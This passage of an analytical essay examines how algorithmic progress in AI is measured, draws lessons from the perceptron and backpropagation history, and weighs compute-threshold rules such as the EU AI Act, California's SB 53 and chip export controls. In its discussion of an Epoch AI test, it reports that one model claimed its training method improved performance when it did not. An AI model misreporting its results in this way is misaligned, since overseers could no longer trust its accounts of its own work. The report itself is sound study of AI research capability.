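The choice of Llama 2 as the starting point therefore matters. It was the best model in the data for its period, but OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 four months earlier. Starting the comparison with GPT-4 would show much less growth in compute and give algorithms a larger share.

Patel and Han's 1.57-fold annual rate is also consistent with Ho's 3-fold rate. Patel and Han measured small models on different tests, and Gundlach's curves predict smaller gains at 10¹⁹ FLOP than at the frontier. The figure for running costs could be right even if every estimate for training were wrong.

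Two estimates of how much compute the transformer saved over older designs differ by a factor of about 40. Ho and colleagues, using a formula in which the transformer lowers the loss by the same proportion at every scale, estimated an 8.4-fold saving at 10²² FLOP, with a 90 per cent interval of 4.2 to 19.5. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to a 352-fold saving at nearly the same compute. Their comparison is better controlled, since they trained both designs on the same text, but it relies on a long extrapolation. Training a well-tuned LSTM with 10²⁰ FLOP would test that extrapolation and would cost little by the standards of a commercial laboratory.

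Estimates of the gains from better data also differ. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison, at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, in which most older web collections were within 3-fold of one another in efficiency, although the best new one reportedly gave a 10-fold gain. Patel and Han's 12-fold gain at a smaller scale could mean that the newest collections are much better, or that filtering helps small models most. Repeating their experiment with 100 or 1,000 times the compute could show which explanation is right.

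None of the estimates covers a period in which compute stopped growing. Forethought's 13-month halving time describes how methods found while compute was growing rapidly would have performed at a fixed scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers facing a long shortage of compute might develop methods that make better use of small training runs, as university groups already do to some extent. If so, even an accurate measurement of past progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP would understate what researchers could achieve under such a shortage.

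## What the perceptron history implies for these estimates

Anyone who estimates algorithmic progress has to decide how large a test to run, when a method counts as new, and what to call an algorithm. People who judged neural networks between the 1960s and the 1980s made similar decisions with much less evidence, and we now know how some of them turned out.

### Small networks as evidence about large ones

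Rumelhart and his colleagues trained a small network to detect whether a row of six points, each on or off, was the same from either end. The network had only two hidden units. One added up the points on the left and subtracted their mirror images on the right, and the other did the reverse, so a symmetrical row left both off. This works only if mismatches in different pairs can't cancel out. Training gave the three pairs weights in the ratio 1:2:4, which prevents them from cancelling.

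In 1988 Minsky and Papert took growing weights like these as a sign that such networks would fail on larger problems. In this design, each extra pair of points doubles the largest weight. With 40 points, the largest weight would be about 524,000 (2¹⁹) times the smallest, and training would have to set all the weights precisely enough to keep the pairs distinct.

The arithmetic is right for a network with two hidden units. But a larger network could have two hidden units for each pair of points, one that fires if only the left point is on and one that fires if only the right point is. Every connection weight can then be 1 or −1, however long the row is, and 40 points need 40 hidden units. The growth in the weights therefore came from the two-unit design. Nobody could tell from the six-point network whether backpropagation would find the solution with small weights in a larger network.

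Craig Fields of DARPA admitted that year that his agency's programme was a gamble without a theory to support it. Minsky and Papert had no theory of large trained networks either, so their forecast was also a gamble, although they presented it with more confidence. Fields's position was sounder because he proposed to fund the tests that might settle the question.

Neural networks lost ground in the 1990s, and an observer in 2000 could reasonably have said that Minsky and Papert had won the argument. The ImageNet result of 2012 reversed that judgement, on a task that has little in common with parity or symmetry.

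A small test can be similarly misleading about an improvement whose benefit grows with scale. Forethought reports that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28-fold at 10¹⁷. Suppose a new design has the same advantage over an old one, but its first version is so badly tuned that it wastes nine-tenths of its compute. At 10¹⁵ FLOP it would be only 0.6 times as efficient as the old design, and a tester would probably drop it. At 10¹⁷ FLOP it would be 2.8 times as efficient. Forethought concludes that larger experiments make such methods easier to discover, because researchers need less skill or judgement to notice them.

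Small tests can also make a method look better than it will at larger scales. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that filtering the training text helps when compute is scarce but becomes harmful as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. The early perceptrons are an older example. They did well in small demonstrations, and Minsky and Papert then proved that certain requirements grow with the size of the retina. The history therefore supports testing at several scales rather than assuming that small experiments generally underrate new ideas. Results from any single scale deserve distrust, including those from the 10¹⁹ FLOP at which Patel and Han compared methods and data.

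A small case can still settle a question when there is a proof. No single unit can compute exclusive-or, however much compute is available. The 1988 forecast extended a trend from a few small networks to all large ones, which is much weaker evidence than a proof.

### When a method counts as new

Werbos's thesis described backpropagation in 1974, and most network researchers adopted it after 1986. Someone measuring algorithmic progress by decade could credit the method to the 1970s or the 1980s. To see how much the choice matters, suppose, using invented numbers, that the method brought a 100-fold gain in efficiency and that everything else improved by 20 per cent a year.

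| Date used for the method | Annual gain, 1970–80 | Annual gain, 1980–90 | Annual gain, 1970–90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication (1974) | 1.90-fold | 1.20-fold | 1.51-fold |
| Adoption (1986) | 1.20-fold | 1.90-fold | 1.51-fold |

Progress appears to collapse after 1980 if ideas are dated by publication, but to accelerate if they are dated by adoption. An analyst in 1980 who used publication dates and expected the next decade's gain to match the last would have overestimated it by a factor of 100, measured by those same dates. The two methods give the same total over the whole twenty years only because both dates fall inside the period. A study that began in 1975 and used publication dates would leave out backpropagation entirely.

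Ho and colleagues used the dates on which developers published their models, so a method enters their estimate when it appears in a published model. That is sensible for predicting how well models will perform, but it is a poor measure of how quickly researchers have new ideas. For example, Hinton and others described the basic idea of mixture-of-experts models in 1991, but it became common in large language models only in the 2020s. Dating the idea to 1991 removes it from an estimate for 2012 to 2023. If the idea gives a 7-fold gain, one of the figures Forethought cites, counting it in that period multiplies the annual rate by 1.19, enough to turn a 2.5-fold annual gain into a 3-fold one.

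Secrecy can now produce the opposite error, in which outsiders date a discovery too late. Werbos published a method that almost nobody used, but a company today may use a method for a year or more without publishing it, and outsiders may then credit it to whichever rival publishes first. Cunningham and colleagues note that even the amount of compute used to train models since 2024 is uncertain, and ask companies to disclose it. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether a better model reflects a new method or a bigger training run.

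### What counts as an algorithm

Olazaran quotes the historian Thomas Kuhn on how textbooks make a science's past look like a straight path to its present: "The temptation to write history backward is both omnipresent and perennial". After 1986 the accepted history of neural networks centred on a missing training method. Anyone who accepts that history and tries to measure the contribution of ideas will start by looking for learning rules, and could easily overlook Hopfield's network, which drew people into the field for other reasons.

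Cunningham and colleagues explain that modern estimates usually treat algorithmic progress as a residual, the improvement that remains after subtracting the effect of more training compute, much as growth accounting treats technical advance. Anything not classified as compute therefore counts as "algorithms" by default.

Even a careful experiment leaves open how much of a gain to credit to ideas and how much to hardware. Suppose a developer switches from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP to a transformer trained with 10²² FLOP. By Gundlach and colleagues' curves, an LSTM would need 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the new model, so effective compute has grown 13-million-fold. The extra compute accounts for 10,000-fold of this and the transformer for the remaining 1,300-fold. But at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the transformer would have increased effective compute only 62-fold. The other factor of 21 required both the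 transformer and the extra compute.

| Treatment of the 21-fold gain | Algorithms' share (log scale) | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as algorithmic | 44% | 56% |
| Counted as an effect of scaling | 25% | 75% |
| Divided by the Shapley value | 34% | 66% |

People who choose different rows can agree about every model, loss and FLOP. More measurements would not settle their disagreement, because it is about a definition.

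"Data" is just as ambiguous. When a company writes a program to remove poor web pages from its training text, Patel and Han count the gain as data, while under Ho's formula it would count as algorithmic. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the label also combines things with different prospects. Filtering web text seems to give a one-time boost, but companies can keep buying or building data for the later stages of training, and AI systems might eventually produce much of it. A single forecast of "data progress" will probably be wrong about at least one of these.

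This problem is easier to fix now than it was in the perceptron case. Students in the 1970s who learned that neural networks were a dead end had few ways to check, because most of the work had stopped. A reader today who dislikes Patel and Han's categories can move filtering into another column and redo the sum. Relabeling changes how much credit "algorithms" receive, but not how well a given model performs.

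### Whether compute steers the search for ideas

Cunningham and colleagues' paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, came out in September 2026. It sets out when AI systems that help with AI research would accelerate their own progress without any growth in compute or human staff. In the version they try to calibrate, this happens if

(return to research) × (effect of algorithms on capability) × (effect of capability on research effort) > 1

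Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been roughly tripling each year. They use 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on capability, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many benchmarks. The product then exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research effort by more than about 15 per cent. Engineers at Anthropic reported a 4-fold boost from AI after the company's models had gained about 16 points, which works out at 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think even that is probably too high, although they expect the figure to rise.

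The 6.5 is the weakest figure here. It comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute, so applying it to algorithms assumes that doubling efficiency is worth as much as doubling compute. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that scale-dependent improvements undermine this assumption. If compute stayed fixed and better algorithms were worth only half as much, the threshold would rise from 15 to about 31 per cent a point. In their extreme model, where algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them, better algorithms would eventually add nothing.

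This might be too pessimistic if, as they also suggest, growing compute led researchers to methods that suit large training runs. Economists use the term "directed technical change" for innovation that makes more use of whichever input is becoming cheaper or more plentiful. With a fixed compute budget, researchers, or AI systems working for them, might find quite different methods.

The perceptron history gives this idea some support. Backpropagation learned parity too slowly to count as efficient by the 1960s standard of a few thousand trials, even though the run needed only minutes of machine time. Cheaper computing changed that standard and made a slow but general method acceptable.

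But part of the same history points the other way. Control theorists had the labour-saving backward calculation by about 1960, when computing was extremely expensive, and that scarcity may have been a reason to look for it. Network researchers lacked experience in training multilayer networks with it, which they could gain only by using computer time.

Some modern evidence suggests that people can keep finding improvements when the target is fixed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 was small by 2026 standards, so this progress was well below the frontier. It does not show what researchers would find under a lasting shortage, though, because the people who made these improvements could borrow ideas from companies whose budgets were growing.

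Experiments in which AI models do the research give more direct evidence on the question, because the experimenter can fix the amount of computing. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each and no internet access. The models had to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

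OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 per cent when Epoch AI compared results after similar running times. The method from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not improve performance, although the model reported that it had. Both models repeated nearly identical runs, so lucky results made their methods look better than they were.

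Epoch AI also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the human paper, but both still fell short of the paper's results. Fable 5.1 began to implement the human method and abandoned it after several discouraging experiments, much as Hinton nearly gave up on backpropagation when the weights of his first network looked wrong.

A budget for experiments is therefore not enough to produce a good method, even for a system that can write all the code. But this evidence covers only one invention and a handful of models, and the results may soon be out of date. Six weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

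The direction of automated research may depend more on how expensive ideas are to test than on how hard they are to think of. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* observes that AI agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but that in much of AI research it is not. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect AI to help more with making models cheaper to run than with new network designs. A design whose advantage shows only in large training runs is expensive to verify, so automated researchers on a small budget would tend to find the improvements that show up in small tests, whether or not those are the most valuable at scale.

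### How far the comparison holds

The perceptron controversy is a single case, and people remember it because neural networks later succeeded. Methods that failed in small tests and were rightly abandoned get little historical study. The controversy shows that a confident judgement from small experiments can be wrong, but not how often. To estimate that, researchers would need a list of methods that looked poor at small scale, chosen before anyone knew how they would perform at large scale.

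The warning about small tests does not depend on the perceptron's history. Gundlach and colleagues measured an advantage that grew with compute within a single set of experiments, which anyone with a larger budget can extend. The point about labels does not depend on that history either, because it follows from the arithmetic of dividing a joint gain.

Errors in dating an advance should be smaller now. In the 1960s the field had three main American groups, and Werbos could not find one influential person to take up his method. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at the leading AI companies have been growing 2-fold to 3-fold a year, so a useful published method is unlikely to go twelve years without users. But many modern estimates cover very short periods. Moving a 7-fold gain into or out of a two-and-a-half-year window changes the annual rate by a factor of 2.2, so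 even a few months' delay could matter.

The size of the change in the 1980s is no guide to present progress, because trained hidden units took the field from failure to success, while most of the changes in modern estimates made a method that already worked more efficient. Reinforcement learning for reasoning may be the closest modern parallel, because it may not work at all below a certain scale.

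Comparing the perceptron's history with AI today most weakens the inference that cheap compute steers research. Computers improved between 1960 and 1986 for reasons that had almost nothing to do with neural networks. Sejnowski could run NETtalk on a VAX because businesses and laboratories had wanted minicomputers for other work. AI companies now buy compute specifically for AI, and much of it is experiment compute, used to find and test methods rather than for the final training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

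Today, better methods also lead to more compute, because they produce better models, which bring in revenue and investment to pay for chips. A correlation between growing compute and methods that suit large scale could therefore mean that compute influenced which methods researchers found, or that companies bought more compute because they had found methods that could use it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute each research team gets, to measure how far one can replace the other. If the companies also recorded which methods each team found and tested them at several scales, they could learn whether a tight budget changes which methods researchers find or only how many.

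## What the case implies for rules based on computing power

Several governments use computing power to decide which AI models or chips need official attention. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies to a model. Such a rule works only if compute is a reasonable guide to what a model can do, and compute becomes a worse guide as developers learn to build more capable models with less of it.

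### The rules in December 2026

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it, for example because many businesses use it.

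These duties have applied since August 2025. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, but enforcement of the rules already in effect began on 2 August, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

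California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Developers of models above the threshold must publish information about each one when they release it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. A 2023 federal executive order used the same figure, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

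US export controls apply to chips instead of models. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. Under the 2023 version of the rule, a chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles, and the main limit is 4,800. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992, just over the limit. In January 2026 the department began considering licences for some faster chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case.

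| Rule | What officials count | What follows | Assumed link to capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP in training | A presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can contest | Models above the threshold are probably among the most capable |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Duties to publish and report | Models that could cause catastrophes need very large training runs |
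| US chip export controls | A chip's speed and number format | The exporter needs a licence | Developers with fewer or slower chips will build weaker models |

The EU and California rules do not limit how much compute a developer may use. Only the export controls restrict the supply.

### Three years of erosion

Suppose that training a model to the level of performance that worries a legislator today takes exactly 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute needed halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it halves 4.5 times in three years. A developer could then reach the same performance with 10²⁵ / 2^4.5, or about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is far below the threshold.

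The erosion is much slower if we count only the gains measured in small models. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale between 2012 and 2023, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

| Assumed rate | Fall over three years | Compute for the same performance |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 8 months (Ho and colleagues) | 23-fold | 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Halving every 13 months (Forethought, with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP) | 7-fold | 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
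| Less than 100-fold in 11 years (Gundlach and colleagues, small models) | Less than 3.5-fold | More than 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The range is wide, but the estimates overlap. At the slow end of Ho's interval, a halving every 22 months, the estimate is 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the small-scale figure.

The eight-month rate is the better guide to how soon developers below the EU's threshold could match the models that first crossed it. Developers can still train models above the threshold, so smaller developers can copy methods proved at scale or train on the output of larger models. The actual fall could be faster. Mertens and colleagues found a 50-fold drop among major developers over little more than two years at most, whereas halving every eight months would give a drop of about 10-fold in that time.

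The small-scale figure is more relevant to a cap on the size of training runs, because a cap would prevent the part of algorithmic progress that comes from applying methods at larger scale. The figure still needs caution, since it comes from models many orders of magnitude smaller than any likely cap and includes the one-time gain from inventing the transformer. Also, the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell about 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2026, which suggests faster progress at a modest fixed target.

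### Whether to lower the threshold or raise it

Whether erosion calls for a lower threshold depends on what the threshold is for. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that better algorithms also let more companies and universities train models of a given capability. A regulator who keeps lowering the threshold to track that capability will end up supervising many small developers.

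Regulators could instead raise the threshold to keep pace with the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler estimated that training compute had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a threshold that started at 10²⁵ FLOP would reach 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP after three years. If the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every eight months, a threshold tied to that level would fall to 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP over the same period, about 1,450 times lower.

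Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", and lists algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency among the reasons, but does not specify whether to raise or lower it. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler take this to mean the most advanced at any given time, which implies that the threshold should rise. They also think the reference to hardware efficiency may reflect a misunderstanding, because cheaper chips let more developers afford 10²⁵ FLOP but don't change what a model can do with it.

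If the threshold does not change, the number of models above it will grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

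A fixed threshold can therefore miss small models that now match the ones that worried legislators, while still covering large models that are no longer unusual.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute usually lowers a model's loss, a model with lower loss is usually more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more harm, but each of these relationships is imprecise. They argue that a regulator first needs an easy way to find the few models worth examining, and that no other measure does this as well.

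A developer can estimate its training compute before training starts, from the planned size of the model and the amount of text, whereas a capability test has to wait until the model exists. The companies that rent out computing power can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. Computing on this scale is also hard to hide, because reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would take a thousand A100 chips about a year. Each chip does about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed.

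A compute threshold is also harder to cheat on than a benchmark score, which is easier to manipulate, because a developer that trains with less compute, using the same methods, gets a weaker model. And because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts the developers who can least afford to comply. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a final training run at about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶, excluding staff and experiments.

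They would use the threshold only to trigger notification, testing and a few precautions that a developer could drop if they proved unnecessary. The test results would then determine what else the developer had to do. Regulators use similar filters elsewhere. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although a platform of that size may be harmless.

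*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes the same distinction, and advises against using compute to decide whether a company may go ahead with something dangerous. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that the harm from a mistake depends on what the law requires. Making a developer register a harmless model does little harm, but banning the model does much more. This is the best answer to the erosion example. A filter can be wrong fairly often and still be useful if officials can correct it and little depends on it alone.

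### Why critics distrust the number

Sara Hooker, who proposed the hardware lottery, thinks compute thresholds are a badly designed filter. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that nobody had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number. Some known harms, such as toxic text and the leaking of memorised private data, get worse as models grow, but they also appear in models far below either threshold.

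Her evidence that size is a poor guide includes Falcon 180B, a 180-billion-parameter model that Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperformed with 8 billion. The example is weaker as evidence about compute, because Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, Falcon took about five times as much compute as Llama 3 8B, although it had more than 22 times as many parameters. It is still a problem for a compute threshold that the weaker model used more compute, but better data and methods could explain a fivefold difference.

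Hooker's objection about measurement has become more serious since 2024. She warned that developers could manipulate the count because the rules did not define precisely which operations to include. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute. Developers now put far more compute into reinforcement learning, so that advice is out of date. The EU and California both count later stages of training, and the preamble to the AI Act also mentions the compute used to generate synthetic training data. But a developer that trains a small model on the output of another company's large one may not know how much compute went into the large one.

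*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that letting a model below a training-compute threshold use more compute for each answer could make it as powerful as models above the threshold. The gains from extra thinking time level off unless researchers find ways to use it. Officials could count this compute toward the threshold, but whether a model crossed it would then depend on how people used the model as well as on how its developer trained it, and officials could not apply the threshold before release.

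Hooker recommends a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several measures of risk. A percentile would solve the problem of ever more models crossing a fixed threshold. But it would also exempt last year's most powerful models as soon as enough larger ones came out, whether or not anyone had learned to manage their risks, and it would always cover some models, even in a year when none was dangerous. The index is the more useful part of her proposal, though officials would have to finish testing a model before they knew whether the law covered it.

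Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misdescribed how existing rules use the compute threshold. Their reply is fair for the EU, where crossing the threshold only creates a presumption, but less convincing for SB 53, which defines a frontier model entirely by operation count. If a much more efficient developer matches a frontier model's capabilities with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the law's frontier-model duties do not apply to the new model.

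### What happens when training gets cheaper

Training costs fall because both chips and algorithms improve. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two consequences. More people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and everyone gets better performance for the same money (the performance effect). They report that training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

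The same reasoning applies to a language model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP and $7 million to train. If the price of computation halves every 2.1 years, and algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, then matching that model three years later costs about $115,000. If algorithms improve only at the small-scale rate, it costs at least $740,000. In either case, many more developers could afford it.

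But a developer that still spends $7 million three years later can buy 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the eight-month rate, each of those FLOP will achieve as much as about 23 do today, so the developer's effective compute will be about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A rival that spends ten times as much will still have a tenfold lead in effective compute, and a larger one if new methods work better at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer.

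Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will usually encounter dangerous capabilities first and that others will acquire them later. Regulating the leaders therefore gives governments and companies time to prepare defences. That time may be short if a leading company publishes its model's parameters, since anyone can then use the model without paying to train it.

A lead in compute also matters little once programs have mastered a task. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a company with a thousand times the compute gains almost nothing on that task. A dangerous capability could work the same way. If a model can already help someone make a weapon, a better model elsewhere may do little to reduce the danger unless it helps with defence.

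A computing-power threshold that rises with the frontier has a clear but limited purpose: it lets officials see new capabilities early. Once those capabilities become cheap, officials need other rules to deal with them, such as controls on the materials or services that a criminal would also need.

### Whether less compute would mean fewer discoveries

Limits on compute could prevent researchers from finding new methods as well as keep developers from using known ones. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that researchers with more compute can run more experiments to check their ideas. Because small tests can miss methods whose advantage grows with scale, Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, whether from energy shortages, chip supply or regulation, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

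In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed 36 innovations that developers had used in training the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 models, and added up the compute used in each original paper's experiments. The transformer paper's experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight graphics processors, which is about 1/250,000 of the EU's threshold.

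Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute. Limiting researchers to the amount used to train GPT-2, or to eight Nvidia H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half of the list. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also thinks US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which already have enough chips for this kind of research.

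The type of limit matters as well as its size. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP because they were faster ways to get the same answer from a calculation. Some of these still needed many chips at once. Researchers tested ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training over many processors, on hardware with the speed of about 50 H100s. A cap on total FLOP would have permitted that work, but a cap on hardware could have stopped it.

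Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, the earlier research that each paper built on, later tests of whether a method still worked in larger models, and whatever companies discovered and kept secret. The totals therefore understate the compute that discovery required. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would have stopped unpromising runs sooner and found other ways to save compute. The compute used in the experiments also grew about 2.5-fold a year, and if the trends continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A cap that would have had little effect in 2017 could seriously hinder research by then.

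The transformer is good evidence for both sides. Inventing it took little computing power, so Barnett is right that a fairly strict cap would not have prevented it. Gundlach and colleagues credit the change to transformers with 72 per cent, in logarithmic terms, of the efficiency gain they measured at 2023 scale, so the most valuable item on Barnett's list was one that such a cap would have allowed. But most of that value appeared only when developers trained much larger models. A cap in 2017 would probably have delayed the benefits, and perhaps the recognition that the transformer was worth developing, more than it delayed the invention itself.

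The history of backpropagation shows that a low cost doesn't mean researchers will run an experiment soon. Someone could have trained the small parity network for a few dollars in the early 1960s, but nobody published such an experiment for about twenty years. Barnett's list contains only methods that somebody did find, in a field with thousands of researchers and companies eager to test promising results. It shows which experiments researchers could have run under a cap, but not whether they would have tried the same things or how soon. The history doesn't show that a cap would work, either. Network researchers in the 1960s had enough compute for the small experiments but lacked a reason to run them, whereas researchers today already know that such experiments can produce valuable results.

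### What this means for proposed caps

The distinction between finding a method and benefiting from it affects how strict a cap on computing power would need to be. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. Its drafters assumed that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. On that assumption, a run at the cap after five years could produce a model that would have needed 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. They therefore also proposed restricting research on algorithms, which they admitted would normally be a bad idea.

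At the small-scale rate, the same run would be worth at most about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP after five years. Forethought concludes that if most past gains depended on scale, a cap on training runs would be more effective than its supporters have assumed, and the case for monitoring or banning research would be weaker. This matters for enforcement because inspecting a data centre is much easier than stopping people from having ideas.

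Some people have proposed slowing the search for better algorithms while letting training runs keep growing. Forethought doubts this would work, because larger runs make it easier to notice methods whose benefits depend on scale.

Forethought's case for caps depends on future methods resembling past ones. Future methods may differ if a lasting cap pushes researchers towards ones that suit small runs, as Barnett and Cunningham and colleagues suggest it could. Anyone designing a cap would do better to measure progress at the capped size every year than to rely on either rate.

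The evidence suggests that export controls can preserve a country's lead in AI but are a poor way to keep a particular capability from a rival permanently. Mertens and colleagues found that training compute explains most of the performance at the frontier, so a country with far fewer chips would struggle to build the most capable models even if its researchers were just as inventive. It could still find new methods and match last year's models with relatively little compute.

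### Limits based on capability

An alternative is to regulate what models can do. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a version of this on 30 November 2026. According to The Next Web's report *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

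Their suggested measure, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. This is another way of expressing the loss in a scaling law:

perplexity = e^loss

If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Better prediction lowers perplexity. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, and a loss of 1.9 to about 6.7.

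A perplexity limit would avoid the erosion in the three-year example. If a new algorithm lets a developer reach the same loss with a twentieth of the compute, a compute threshold may no longer cover the resulting model, but a perplexity limit still does. Regulators would not need to work out how much of the improvement came from ideas, data or hardware. But they would need to choose a fixed test text and allow for differences in how models split text into tokens. They also couldn't measure anything until training was under way, so they would lose one of the main advantages of counting compute, which is that it can be estimated before training starts.

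Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with other companies on the problem. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan knew the measure well, having led the 2020 work that showed how predictably a language model's loss falls with scale.

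His last objection is the most damaging. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics or programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company close to the limit could stop the first stage of training early and use the rest of its compute for reinforcement learning. The model's perplexity would stay within the agreed range while its abilities grew. Tests of specific dangerous abilities would catch some of these gains, but a company would have to run them on the finished model. Even then, a low score might only mean that the testers had not found the right way to prompt it.
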